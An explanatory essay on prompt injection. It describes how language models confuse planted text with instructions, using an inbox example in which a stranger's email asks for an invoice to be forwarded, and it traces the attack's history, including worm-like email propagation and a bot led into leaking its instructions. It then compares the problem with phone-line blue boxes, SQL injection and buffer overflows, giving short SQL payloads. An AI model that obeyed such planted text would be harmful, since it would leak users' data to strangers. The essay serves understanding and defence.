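# Controlling machines through chat: why mixing instructions with content makes language models insecure

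## What does it mean to control a machine through conversation?

People direct conversational AI assistants by typing questions or requests in ordinary language. These assistants run on large language models, systems that have learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies have connected these models to mailboxes, calendars, web browsers and code editors, so a typed sentence can now send an email or delete a file. The models also read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and they receive that text in the same form as the user's instructions. Someone who plants an instruction in that text can sometimes get the model to carry it out, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

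### How a model turns text into more text

Before a language model processes a message, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The full sequence of tokens the model reads is called its context. It includes the user's latest request, the earlier conversation, any documents the software has fetched and, usually, instructions from the company that built the product. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this for each token in the reply.

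The formula has no separate slot for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Older ways of giving a computer orders have a fixed place for the order. For example, the typed command `mv "delete everything" archive` moves a file named "delete everything" into a folder. The shell (the program that reads such lines) takes the first word as the name of the program to run and passes the rest along as names of files and folders. The grammar determines which part is the order before anything runs, so the shell treats "delete everything" only as a file name. If the user misspells `mv`, the shell prints an error and stops.

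A request in ordinary language leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, mentions a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The user's words allow that reading, so the model has to work out from the circumstances what the user probably wants. OpenAI tells its models to weigh intent and context as well as the literal words, and even to allow for a user who has left out a "not". People like these systems in large part because someone who can't program can give a vague, incomplete, misspelt order and still get the right result. But the action then depends on how the model interprets its context, and the user may have written only a small part of that context.

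### From transcripts to agents

Early language models, such as the GPT-3 model OpenAI released in 2020, were built to continue text. Users found that they could turn GPT-3 into a chatbot by giving it what looked like the transcript of a conversation, with a question on a line beginning "User:" and then a line containing only "Assistant:". The most likely continuation was an answer. Thomas (2025), in *Why smart instruction-following makes prompt injection easier*, calls this the "transcript hack" and notes that it worked without any special training. The labels were ordinary text, so a user who typed "Assistant:" in the middle of a question produced the same kind of text as the developer who had set up the transcript.

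Developers built other products on GPT-3 in much the same way. They wrote a prompt, the opening text that gives the model its task. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) compared these prompts to writing assignments for a middle-schooler. To make a translation service, a developer wrote one sentence asking for a translation and had the software paste the customer's text in after it.

In March 2022 OpenAI published a more direct way to make a model follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used people's preferences between rival outputs as a reward signal to train GPT-3 further, so that it would follow a broad range of written instructions. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the stages of training in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The model first learns to predict the next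 token of raw internet text, then does the same with a small, high-quality set of ideal assistant answers. Developers use human comparisons to train a second model to score outputs, and the first model then learns to generate tokens that score well. After this training, an order in the context tends to produce compliance, but the context is still a single sequence of tokens.

Formal labels then replaced the typed "User:" and "Assistant:". In OpenAI's format, a conversation is a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. OpenAI uses "system" for its own messages, "developer" for the maker of the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's earlier output and "tool" for results from other programs. (Elsewhere, "system prompt" usually means the developer's standing instructions, as it does in NIST's usage.) The application sets the role, and the model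 can't change it. A chat template then joins the messages and their labels back into a single stream of tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that the labels also rank authority, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

Tools are programs that the model can call, for instance to fetch a web page or send an email. The developer lists them in the context with a note on how to use each one. When the model generates a message addressed to a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the context as a new message and runs the model again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea through two research systems: Toolformer, a model that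 learned which outside service to call, when and with what arguments, and ReAct, a model that alternated between written reasoning and actions. ChatGPT plugins and Microsoft's Bing Chat brought tools to the public within months of ChatGPT's release.

A model that works through several steps with tools is an agent. In OpenAI's examples, agents do routine but consequential jobs, such as booking flights and a hotel through the user's saved travel account, editing a programmer's files directly, or clearing old newsletters out of a mailbox. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to work out for themselves any details the user leaves out.

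### One inbox, several writers

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails and add any meetings to the calendar. The assistant can read mail, send mail and write to the calendar. One of the emails is from a stranger, who asks the assistant to forward an invoice from the mailbox to an outside address.

Once the assistant has fetched the mail, its context contains text by several writers. The right-hand column follows OpenAI's ranking, which ranks the model maker's own rules above everything shown here.

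| Part of the context | Who wrote it | What the writer may command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions and the list of tools | The developer | What the assistant is for, and its limits |
| "Summarise today's emails and add the meetings to my calendar" | The user | The task, within the developer's limits |
| The call to the mail tool | The model itself | Nothing |
| An email giving a new time for Thursday's budget meeting | A colleague | Nothing directly, though the user has asked for meetings to go in the calendar |
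| An email asking the assistant to forward an invoice | A stranger | Nothing |

The developer's and the user's parts are instructions, which the system should obey because of who gave them. The emails are content, which the system should read and process. They are also untrusted text, because someone other than the user or the developer wrote them.

The mail tool returns the text of the emails, the software adds it to the context, and the model runs again. Because the context now includes the stranger's request, the most likely continuation may be a call to the send tool with the invoice attached. If the model makes that call, the software sends the email even though the stranger never had access to the mailbox, because the call is properly formed and the assistant has permission to send mail.

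A flat ban on acting on anything in an email would stop this, but it would also stop the assistant from doing what the user wants. The colleague's message should change the calendar, because the user asked for that. OpenAI gives quoted text and tool output no authority by default, but an instruction from the user can give them some. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to build a feature normally wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. Both emails reach the model under the same "tool" label, so the model can't use the label to tell the useful one from the dangerous one and has to judge each against what the user asked for.

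In a similar example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help with an email about it. The article ends with a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the email, mention the odd postscript and ask whether the user wrote it. It concedes that its production models don't yet fully meet the specification.

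### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that should not command a model changes what the model does. NIST attributes it to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application, as when a customer of the translation service enters an order instead of a text to translate. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the order in material that the model will read for somebody else. The stranger's email is one example. David C gives another, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

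People often use the term "prompt injection" for jailbreaking too, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon. The developer Simon Willison objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack on applications that combine a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. Maxime reproduces these definitions in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Willison doesn't count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are combined.

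Not everyone draws the distinction where he does. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the user's message impersonates a role with more authority. Keeping the two separate is still useful in practice, because a user who jailbreaks a model wants an outcome that its maker doesn't, whereas the user in the inbox example is the victim. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to protect that user, because forwarding an invoice is harmless when the right person asks for it.

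### Discovery and naming, 2022–2023

The first known report of prompt injection came from Preamble, an AI security company. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the company wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding that injected text could disrupt GPT-3 on classification tasks, and that OpenAI acknowledged the message within half an hour. Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September. A day later, its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same order of events, though he wrote it in December and may have relied on Preamble's account.

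The problem already had a name by the time Preamble went public. On 11 September Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with GPT-3, showed that an instruction in text submitted for translation could make the model print a taunt instead of translating. He then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt, saying that the text might contain tricks and that the model must ignore them, but the model printed the taunt again. The next day, Willison (2022) described the finding in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

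Within days, people were proposing defences and trying to break them. Goodside suggested wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks in a strict data format, but another experimenter, Brian Mastenbrook, found a text that appeared to get around this. One GPT-3 variant already took its instruction and its input as separate parameters, yet it also followed instructions placed in the input. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to disclose its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. A day later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

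The stakes were still low. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* recalls the models of 2022 as cut off from outside systems and the flaw as no critical threat to customers. (The Twitter bot is a small exception, since it could at least post in public.)

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could manipulate somebody else's language model by leaving text where the model would retrieve it, which they named indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Their test assistant, which ran on GPT-4 among other models, could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes, using prepared content and no real systems. In one trial, an incoming email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the same injected text, as a computer worm would. They also tested Bing Chat on pages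 opened in Microsoft's browser, and instructions hidden in a page steered the conversation. Some prompts that Bing blocked when a user typed them worked when they came from a page.

These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work but did not measure how often, and one kind was much weaker. Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in the comments of a software package to influence GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. The effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and dropped sharply inside larger programs.

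## What makes a sentence an instruction?

The assistant in the inbox example should obey its user, take a meeting time from the colleague's email and do nothing for the stranger. The wording of a sentence often doesn't settle whether it is an instruction, so software can't reliably find the instructions in the emails by their wording and remove them before the model reads anything. Philosophers of language had worked out why wording isn't enough well before anyone tried to command a computer in plain English.

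### Content and force

People use speech to act as well as to describe, as the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances has made a promise. Philosophers call such acts speech acts, a category that includes requests, warnings, orders and plain assertions.

The sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Its content, what the words mean, stays the same, but its force changes. Force is Austin's term for how the speaker means the hearer to take the words. His student John Searle wrote a speech act as F(p), where F is the force and p the content. If p is the proposition that the door is shut, asserting p gives "The door is shut", asking about it gives "Is the door shut?" and commanding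 it gives "Shut the door!"

The grammar of those three sentences shows their force, but a sentence's grammar doesn't always do so. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a woman sends her husband to the grocer's with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout, the two lists contain the same items. If the shopping didn't match the husband's list, he would have bought the wrong things, but if it didn't match the detective's, the detective would have made a mistake. Someone with only the two lists couldn't tell which was the order and which was the record.

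The imperative mood isn't a reliable guide either. A person who says "The window is open" while shivering is probably asking someone to close it, and "Can you pass the salt?" is usually a request. Searle called these indirect speech acts. Bertolet disagrees, holding that the salt question is only a question, from which the hearer can infer what the speaker wants. On both accounts the hearer should pass the salt, so an assistant has to recognize such wishes.

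Many imperatives aren't orders. Austin noted that "shut it" becomes advice if the speaker adds "I should", permission with "if you like" and a challenge with "if you dare". Someone who overhears "shut the door" may have caught only the end of "I intend to shut the door". An actor who shouts "Open the gates!" on stage isn't giving the theatre staff an order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* covers an exchange about whether a language could have a special mark for real orders. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought such a mark would be pointless, because jokers and actors would start using it at once. R. M. Hare replied that a society could agree to treat a certain expression as binding even on stage. In chat software, anyone could type the "User:" and "Assistant:" labels of the GPT-3 era, just as Davidson's actor could use the mark. Modern role labels are closer to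 Hare's idea, since the application sets them. But a role label shows only which message a sentence arrived in, and the user who wrote that message may have been quoting somebody else's order.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the examples "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to talk about a word. The distinction also applies to whole sentences. A user who writes "Delete the draft" is using the sentence to request a deletion, while a user who asks whether "Delete the draft" is too blunt for a button label is mentioning it to get an opinion and doesn't want the draft deleted.

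Quotation marks help a reader tell words that are being used from words that are only being mentioned, but speech has no obvious equivalent, and writers often use italics, indentation or nothing instead. People can also use and mention the same words at once. Someone who writes "Tell them we accept 'delivery by Friday'" is quoting a supplier's words and making them part of a new instruction.

Machines that take spoken commands have the same problem. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency team, gives the example of someone dictating the manual for a dictation program. They need to say "delete last word" and have those words appear on the page, but the program normally treats them as a command.

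OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024 and quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already included the rule that quoted text carries no authority by default. The rule can only be a default, because people sometimes quote an order so that someone will carry it out.

### What people go by besides the words

Besides grammar, Austin lists other things that show an utterance's force, including tone of voice, gestures such as winks and frowns, and the circumstances, as when someone explains that "coming from him, I took it as an order". Depending on the speaker's tone, "It's going to charge" can be a warning, a question or a protest. Austin thought punctuation conveys this difference only crudely in writing.

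The speaker's identity matters especially for commands, because a command needs authority. Austin imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom says "Go and pick up wood". The other can answer "I don't take orders from you", though the same words from a ship's captain would bind the crew. One of his explanations is that the hearer must already have given the speaker authority, for instance by promising to obey. This idea applies well to assistants, because we can ask of any order who gave its author the right to issue it. Searle and Vanderveken add that requests and commands both aim to get the hearer to act, but only someone giving a command relies on a position of authority. A stranger who writes to an assistant can therefore make a request, which the user is free to grant or refuse.

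People can also usually tell one source from another. A secretary who is handed a letter and told to "deal with this" hears the manager's words and reads the letter-writer's, but still has to work out what the manager wants done. CERT.at recounts a second-hand story about a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary did what it demanded. Knowing more about the executive's purpose, or asking a quick question, would have helped.

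A model that has only text gets little of this. The text carries no tone or gesture, and the chat template puts everything into one sequence, so a spoken request and a written document arrive in the same form. Role labels preserve some information about who is speaking, but emails from the colleague and the stranger both arrive under the label "tool", and a name typed in an email doesn't prove who typed it. The model has the user's request, but usually not the years of working together that let a secretary notice when something is odd. It can still ask the user a question if the user is there to answer. An agent that sorts a mailbox overnight has nobody to ask, and one that checks every step with its user saves them very little work.

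An agent also has more difficulty than a web browser in establishing provenance, or where a piece of text came from. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a browser usually loads a script from an explicit address over a secure connection. An agent seldom has anything comparable for an instruction it finds in the text it reads.

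AI companies make up for part of this by stating in advance whose orders count. Anthropic names three "principals" for its model Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by level, and a model should by default do nothing if two of the company's own top-level rules conflict. Within a level, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and after that later ones override earlier ones. It is therefore important that a pasted document doesn't count as the user's own words. The document often comes after the request, so any order in it would otherwise override the request.

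### Four cases

Suppose a user pastes in a recipe and asks an assistant to translate it into French. Nearly every sentence in the recipe is an imperative, such as "heat the oven" or "beat the eggs". The assistant should obey the request to translate because it comes from the user. It shouldn't turn on the oven, even if it can, because the recipe's instructions are for whoever cooks the dish. If the last line is "Do not translate this note", the assistant should translate that too. The next day the user might write, "I'm making this tonight, so turn the oven on when I get to that step." The assistant should then act on the line about the oven, although the recipe hasn't changed.

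In another case, a user reads an email from a colleague, Priya, and tells the assistant, "Please do what Priya asks." Priya wants the March sales figures and a later start for Thursday's meeting. The assistant should send the figures and move the meeting, again on the user's authority. Priya couldn't have ordered either directly. She supplied the details of an order that the user gave and can withdraw. If the user had only glanced at the email and it also asked for the entire customer database, "do what Priya asks" would literally cover that request too. The user probably didn't intend that, so the assistant should check with the user. It should also check with the user if it has reason to doubt that Priya wrote the email, because the user delegated the choice only to her.

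People can also delegate authority without saying so. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing login test, and the project contains a file in which its maintainers tell coding assistants which command runs the tests and which folder to leave alone. The assistant should follow the file even though the programmer never mentioned it, because people who set an assistant to work on a project normally want it to work in the project's usual way. By custom, the programmer passes on to the maintainers the authority to direct how the assistant builds and tests the software, but not to have it send the programmer's passwords to a website. If the programmer had downloaded the project from a stranger an hour earlier, the assistant should check even the ordinary build commands more carefully.

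The stranger's email contains a request written for the assistant, but the assistant shouldn't obey anything in it. The user asked for a summary, so the assistant can report that a stranger wants an invoice and let the user decide. The email's wording closely resembles the project file's, since both contain imperatives written for an AI system, but the maintainers' imperatives count because of who wrote them and what the programmer wanted done. The stranger could also drop the imperative and write that the accounts department now receives invoices at a new address. An assistant that believed this might send the next invoice there, so deleting the imperatives from incoming mail wouldn't protect the user.

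### Is the user's request the only instruction?

Whether an assistant should act on a sentence thus depends on where the sentence came from and on what the user has delegated. The source isn't enough by itself, because a user can sensibly ask an assistant to set up a printer by following a web page whose author neither of them knows, and a trusted colleague can ask for things the user never agreed to. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly distinguish a prompt injection from a welcome change of task by the source of the text that led to the change and by the scope of the change. In their example of a welcome change, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue (a report of a bug or a task) on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and summarises both.

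A rule against ever obeying content would block Priya's requests and the project file's instructions as well as the stranger's instructions. A defender of the rule could reply that in Priya's case the only instruction is the user's request, and Priya's email just fills in what that request refers to, much as a clerk told to call the plumber looks up the number. This seems right as an account of authority. It explains why Priya's requests lose their authority once the user changes their mind, and why the assistant shouldn't go beyond what the user wanted.

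However, this doesn't make the rule a workable way to build a system. We can write the assistant's action as a = f(u, c), where u is the user's request and c is the content. If the user asks for a translation, a is a translation of c, whatever c contains. But if the user asks the assistant to carry out Priya's requests, c determines whether it sends a file, moves a meeting or does something else. A system that never let content determine the action would protect the translation task without limiting it, but it couldn't carry out Priya's requests, even if we called her email "data".

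The defender could narrow the rule so that content may direct the assistant only where the user has explicitly allowed it. The programmer would then add "follow the project's instruction file", which is easy to do. The narrower rule works less well when nobody knows at the start what the assistant will need to read. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that users often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest along the way. An agent has to take guidance from a tool's documentation to use the tool, and it may also load skills and add-ons written by outsiders. They compare this to a program that loads plug-ins while it is running, which has long caused security problems. They consider the ability highly desirable in agents but find that security mechanisms for it are not readily available. Unless the surrounding software checks whether each new piece of guidance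 falls within what the user wanted, the language model has to make that judgment.

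## How did older systems mistake content for commands, and what fixed them?

Telephone exchanges, databases and processors have all carried out commands that reached them as ordinary content. These machines responded to a fixed set of signals, so they didn't have to interpret what anyone wanted, as an assistant reading Priya's email does. The problems began when outsiders learned to produce those signals.

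### A whistle on the line

A long-distance call in the 1950s passed through several exchanges, joined by shared lines called trunks. The equipment at each end of a trunk had to signal whether the trunk was free, which number the caller wanted and when somebody hung up. A direct current carried this information on short trunks. Many long trunks had no path for direct current, partly because phone companies had begun to send several conversations over the same wires at different frequencies.

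In *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, Bell System engineers Weaver and Newell (1954) described equipment that sent a steady tone from each end of an idle telephone trunk. The tone stopped when a call began and returned when someone hung up. On lines that could carry it, the engineers used a tone of 2,600 hertz, which is within the range of the human voice. Sending commands along the same path as content is called in-band signalling.

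The choice made economic sense because a tone within the voice range could travel over any line good enough for speech, with no extra equipment along the way. Bell also had a system that put the tone at 3,700 hertz, above the voice range. Astrid's talk *the dangers of in-band signalling* explains that equipment had to detect that tone and recreate it wherever the circuits were rearranged.

Weaver and Newell knew that a voice might imitate the signal by accident. Their main protection, "guard action", relied on speech usually containing many frequencies at once. The receiver compared the energy near 2,600 hertz with the energy at other frequencies and responded only if the first was clearly greater. In tests on trunks out of New York, the long "e" in "feet" caused over 90 per cent of the speech imitations at that frequency. In one series of observations, speech caused 48 of the 69 false signals,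 and an adult whistling caused two.

Guard action worked much less well against deliberate imitation, because a clean whistle at the right pitch contains little sound at other frequencies for the receiver to compare with the tone. *Telecom System Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, mentions an attack on telephone signalling from as early as 1952. Joe Engressia, who had perfect pitch, discovered as a child that he could get free calls by whistling a tone he had heard in the background of a long-distance call. Others built tone generators, which became known as blue boxes.

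The caller dialled a free number and then sent the tone down the line. The far exchange treated this as a hang-up and disconnected the person at the other end. But the caller's own exchange, which handled billing, still had a free call in progress. When the tone stopped, the far exchange treated the trunk as carrying a new call and waited for a number. The caller sent one in the tones that exchanges used between themselves, and the network connected the call without charging for it.

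### Why new tones and arrests didn't end the fraud

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, writes that AT&T could sometimes change its signals, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret. None of this could end the fraud, because an exchange could respond only to sounds carried on the line, and a caller could send any of those sounds.

The frequencies were unlikely to stay secret anyway, because Weaver and Newell had published them in the phone company's own technical journal. Some people blamed the company for the fraud for that reason, according to TechRadar's *How hackers tricked the US phone system using simple musical tones*. The company also had little room to change the tone, because speech imitated lower frequencies far more often and many lines couldn't reliably carry higher ones. Even the 1,600-hertz version, for lines that couldn't carry 2,600 hertz,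 needed a more complicated and expensive receiver.

So the company turned to detection and the law. Gum and Oxford report in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an AT&T magazine article from about 1978, that Bell Laboratories began developing detection equipment in the early 1960s. In 1976 the police arrested 160 people for using such boxes, and courts convicted 144. Owning a device was already a crime in 35 states, and AT&T wanted a federal ban on making, selling or advertising one. The company put its provable losses from the devices at a million dollars a year but thought the true figure might be many times higher.

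Catching blue box users was slow. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony to a national commission on wiretapping about a series of cases in Las Vegas in 1973. The local phone company searched its records for odd calls to free numbers, such as one of 20 minutes or more to an airline's information desk. FBI agents then waited nearby with a search warrant until a technician told them someone was using a box. One agent thought the method would be almost impossible in big-city apartment blocks. The witnesses proposed a law that would also have covered instructions for building a box.

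Bell Laboratories also tried to interfere with the calls. *Arrangement for frustrating fraudulent telephone calls*, a patent by Schweitzer and Shine (1981), describes equipment that detected a suspected blue box and added its own control tones to send the call somewhere the caller hadn't intended. This defence used in-band signalling itself, and it worked only if the equipment recognised the fraud first.

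### A separate channel for the exchanges

*Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes the new system with which AT&T linked an exchange in Madison, Wisconsin, to one in Chicago in May 1976. The exchanges sent commands to each other as data over a separate link that did not carry customers' voices. A caller could still whistle at 2,600 hertz, but the exchanges no longer treated the sound as a signal on these trunks.

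Fraud was only one reason for the change. Ritchie and Menard also complain that the old tones were slow, so a call through several exchanges could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect. The tones could carry only a few different messages, and each voice channel needed its own costly equipment at both ends. AT&T expected to have about 80 per cent of its long-distance trunks on the new system by 1985.

Engineers had known for decades how to separate signals from speech. In a companion article to Ritchie and Menard's, Dahlbom and Ryan describe a trial that began in 1922, in which one telegraph circuit carried the signals for 30 trunks between New York and Philadelphia. The arrangement stayed in service through the 1940s, but few other routes had enough traffic to justify the expense. Computer-controlled exchanges eventually provided a cheaper way to do it.

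A later system of the same type, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), became a standard in the 1980s. It separated the voice from the commands sent between exchanges. Schneier describes the separated commands as those between the phone and the switch, but phones still dialled by sending tones down the voice line. This was safe enough because anyone with a phone is allowed to dial a number. Separate signalling stopped callers from giving commands that only another exchange should give.

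Some equipment kept responding to the old tones. *Telecom System Security* describes two British hackers who broke into a US Air Force base in 1994 through an old phone system in Argentina. It also describes police wiretapping equipment built to work with in-band signalling, which a suspect with a blue box could stop from recording by sending the hang-up tone. The exchange ignored the tone, so the call continued.

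A separate channel for commands protects a system only as long as everyone who can use the channel can be trusted. SS7 kept callers out of the signalling network, but it gave an exchange no way to check who had really sent a command. The designers relied on only phone companies being able to connect. Those companies were mostly state-owned monopolies that trusted one another by default, as the lecture slides *Telephony Fraud* explain. Then governments opened the market and many more companies gained access. *Telecom System Security* gives the example of a British entrepreneur who used a phone company's link to the signalling network to sell the locations of people's mobile phones.

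### How an apostrophe rewrites a database query

Programs ask databases for information in a language called SQL. Suppose a restaurant guide lets visitors type a name and see the address. The developer writes most of the query and has the program join the visitor's text into it:

```
"SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

CERT.at uses a restaurant called Zur Post as an example. If a visitor types that name, the database receives a sensible query:

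```
SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = 'Zur Post'
```

The apostrophes show where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types "Fred's Pizza" ends the name early by accident, and the database returns an error because the leftover letters aren't valid SQL. Another visitor might type `Fred' OR name = 'Anna`, which produces this:

```
SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = 'Fred' OR name = 'Anna'
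```

The visitor has added a second condition to the developer's query, a technique called SQL injection. This is harmless here because the addresses are public. Astrid's talk shows the same trick on a login page, where the attacker's apostrophe ends the user name and a second mark makes the database ignore the rest of the line, which removes the password check.

To prevent it, the developer can leave a gap in the query and send the name separately:

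```
SELECT street FROM restaurants WHERE name = ?
```

Programmers call this a parameterised query or a prepared statement. The database parses the query, meaning it works out the grammatical structure, before it reads the name. By then, the query is fixed as a comparison between one column and one value. The database then compares the name with the stored names, character by character. If the visitor types the text about Fred and Anna, the database searches for a restaurant with that name and finds none.

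If a developer builds a query by putting a visitor's text v between two strings of their own, a and b, the database computes parse(a + v + b), so the query's structure depends on v. With a parameterised query q, the database computes parse(q) first and then runs the result on v, so v cannot change the structure.

### From a hacker magazine to a default setting

An early public account of SQL injection, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on December 25, 1998. The pseudonymous writer had found that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands on one line, so a visitor could add a command to the one a web page was about to send. The visitor didn't need a database password because the page had already logged in, and the added command could get through any firewall that let the page's own queries through. A colleague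 reported this to Microsoft, which, according to the article, answered that it wasn't a problem.

One type of web page already had a defence, which was to double every apostrophe a visitor typed so that SQL would treat it as part of the text. But numbers in SQL have no apostrophes around them. On a page that looked up a phone number, a visitor could get past this defence by typing the number and then a new command, without using an apostrophe. Rain.forest.puppy advised developers to check that numbers contained only digits. He wrote that the best solution was to store the commands on the database server and pass the visitor's input to them as parameters.

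The article included the fix along with the warning, but developers were slow to adopt it. Around 2001, Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* still called the fault "all too common" and blamed developers who didn't understand it or had never heard of it. David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL. A decade of break-ins then led to safer defaults, and he says SQL injection is now rare on websites, though he gives no figures.

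The delay is understandable, because joining strings is the obvious way to build a query and it works as long as visitors type what the developer expects. Someone also had to find and rewrite every unsafe query in existing programs. CERT.at recommends tools that write the queries for the developer, so that safety doesn't depend on remembering a rule. It calls firewalls that screen web traffic for suspicious input a band-aid.

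The placeholder in a parameterised query can hold a value, such as a name or a number, but usually not the name of a table. One of rain.forest.puppy's examples was a sample page shipped with Microsoft's web server that took a table name from the visitor. A developer who needs such a page has to check the name against a list of permitted ones. A parameterised query also doesn't check what the visitor is allowed to see. If someone puts another customer's account number in a request to a bank, the database will return that customer's account unless the program checks who is asking.

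### When content needs markup of its own

Web pages have a similar fault, known as cross-site scripting. HTML, the language of web pages, mixes text with tags, which are instructions to the browser, and one of those tags runs a program. If a search page repeats a visitor's search exactly as typed, and the search contains this tag, the browser of anyone who opens the page will run the program. Websites prevent this by escaping the text, which means replacing the characters that could begin a tag with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. Modern web frameworks do this automatically.

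Escaping is harder to use where people expect the content to have formatting. A webmail service has to show a stranger's email with its headings, links and bold type, which are all written as HTML tags. It can't escape every tag, so it has to keep the harmless ones and remove the rest. An attacker can search for a dangerous tag that it has missed.

Microsoft created a similar problem when it let office documents contain small programs called macros. Users thought of the documents as something to read, but opening one could run code with full access to their accounts. The company later turned macros off by default and barred them from files ending in ".docx". CERT.at says this took ages and that customers suffered countless infections in the meantime.

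### Data that steers a program

A computer stores programs and their data in the same memory, as patterns of bits, and nothing in a pattern shows whether it is an instruction or part of someone's name. Suppose a program written in C reserves 16 bytes for a visitor's name. Nearby it keeps a return address, the location of the code it should run after it has dealt with the name. C doesn't check whether the name fits. If the developer forgot to check too, a long enough name will cause a buffer overflow, spilling past the sixteenth byte and overwriting the return address.

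An accidental overflow usually crashes the program, because the new return address is rarely valid. An attacker can choose the bytes so that the "name" consists of machine instructions and the new return address points to them. The processor then jumps to the attacker's text and runs it as code.

Computer makers responded by separating code from data in memory. The PDP-11/45, a 1970s minicomputer, could already keep the two in separate spaces. Modern processors let the operating system mark parts of memory as non-executable. If the return address points to a marked area, the processor does not run what is there and the program stops.

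Attackers found a way to do without code of their own, called return-oriented programming. A large program already contains many short sequences of instructions that end with a command to return. When the processor reaches that command, it takes the next address from memory that the attacker has overwritten. The attacker fills that memory with a list of addresses, so the processor runs one sequence after another in the order the attacker has chosen. Every instruction that runs belongs to the original program.

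Non-executable memory stopped data from running as code, but it left the return address unprotected. That address looks like data, yet it determines what the program does next. An attacker can sometimes cause harm without changing the return address, by overwriting another nearby value such as the amount of a payment. Similarly, a stranger can tell an assistant that invoices now go to a new address, and the message changes what the assistant does even though it contains no command.

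CERT.at considers memory-safe languages the best fix. These check every write against the space reserved for it, so the long name never reaches the return address. But much software is still written in C and similar languages, and rewriting it is expensive. Hardware can help protect some of it. David C mentions Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, in which the processor labels pieces of memory and checks the labels whenever a program uses that memory. Apple has announced a similar protection, called Memory Integrity Enforcement, but CERT.at wanted to see how it worked in practice before judging it.

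### Do these faults share one cause?

Schneier argues that phone fraud, SQL injection and buffer overflow all happen because data and commands use the same channel. He says a computer remains vulnerable as long as an attacker can make it mistake one for the other, so defenders can block each trick they know about, but there will always be another. David C, who considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, agrees that the older faults come from the same underlying mistake.

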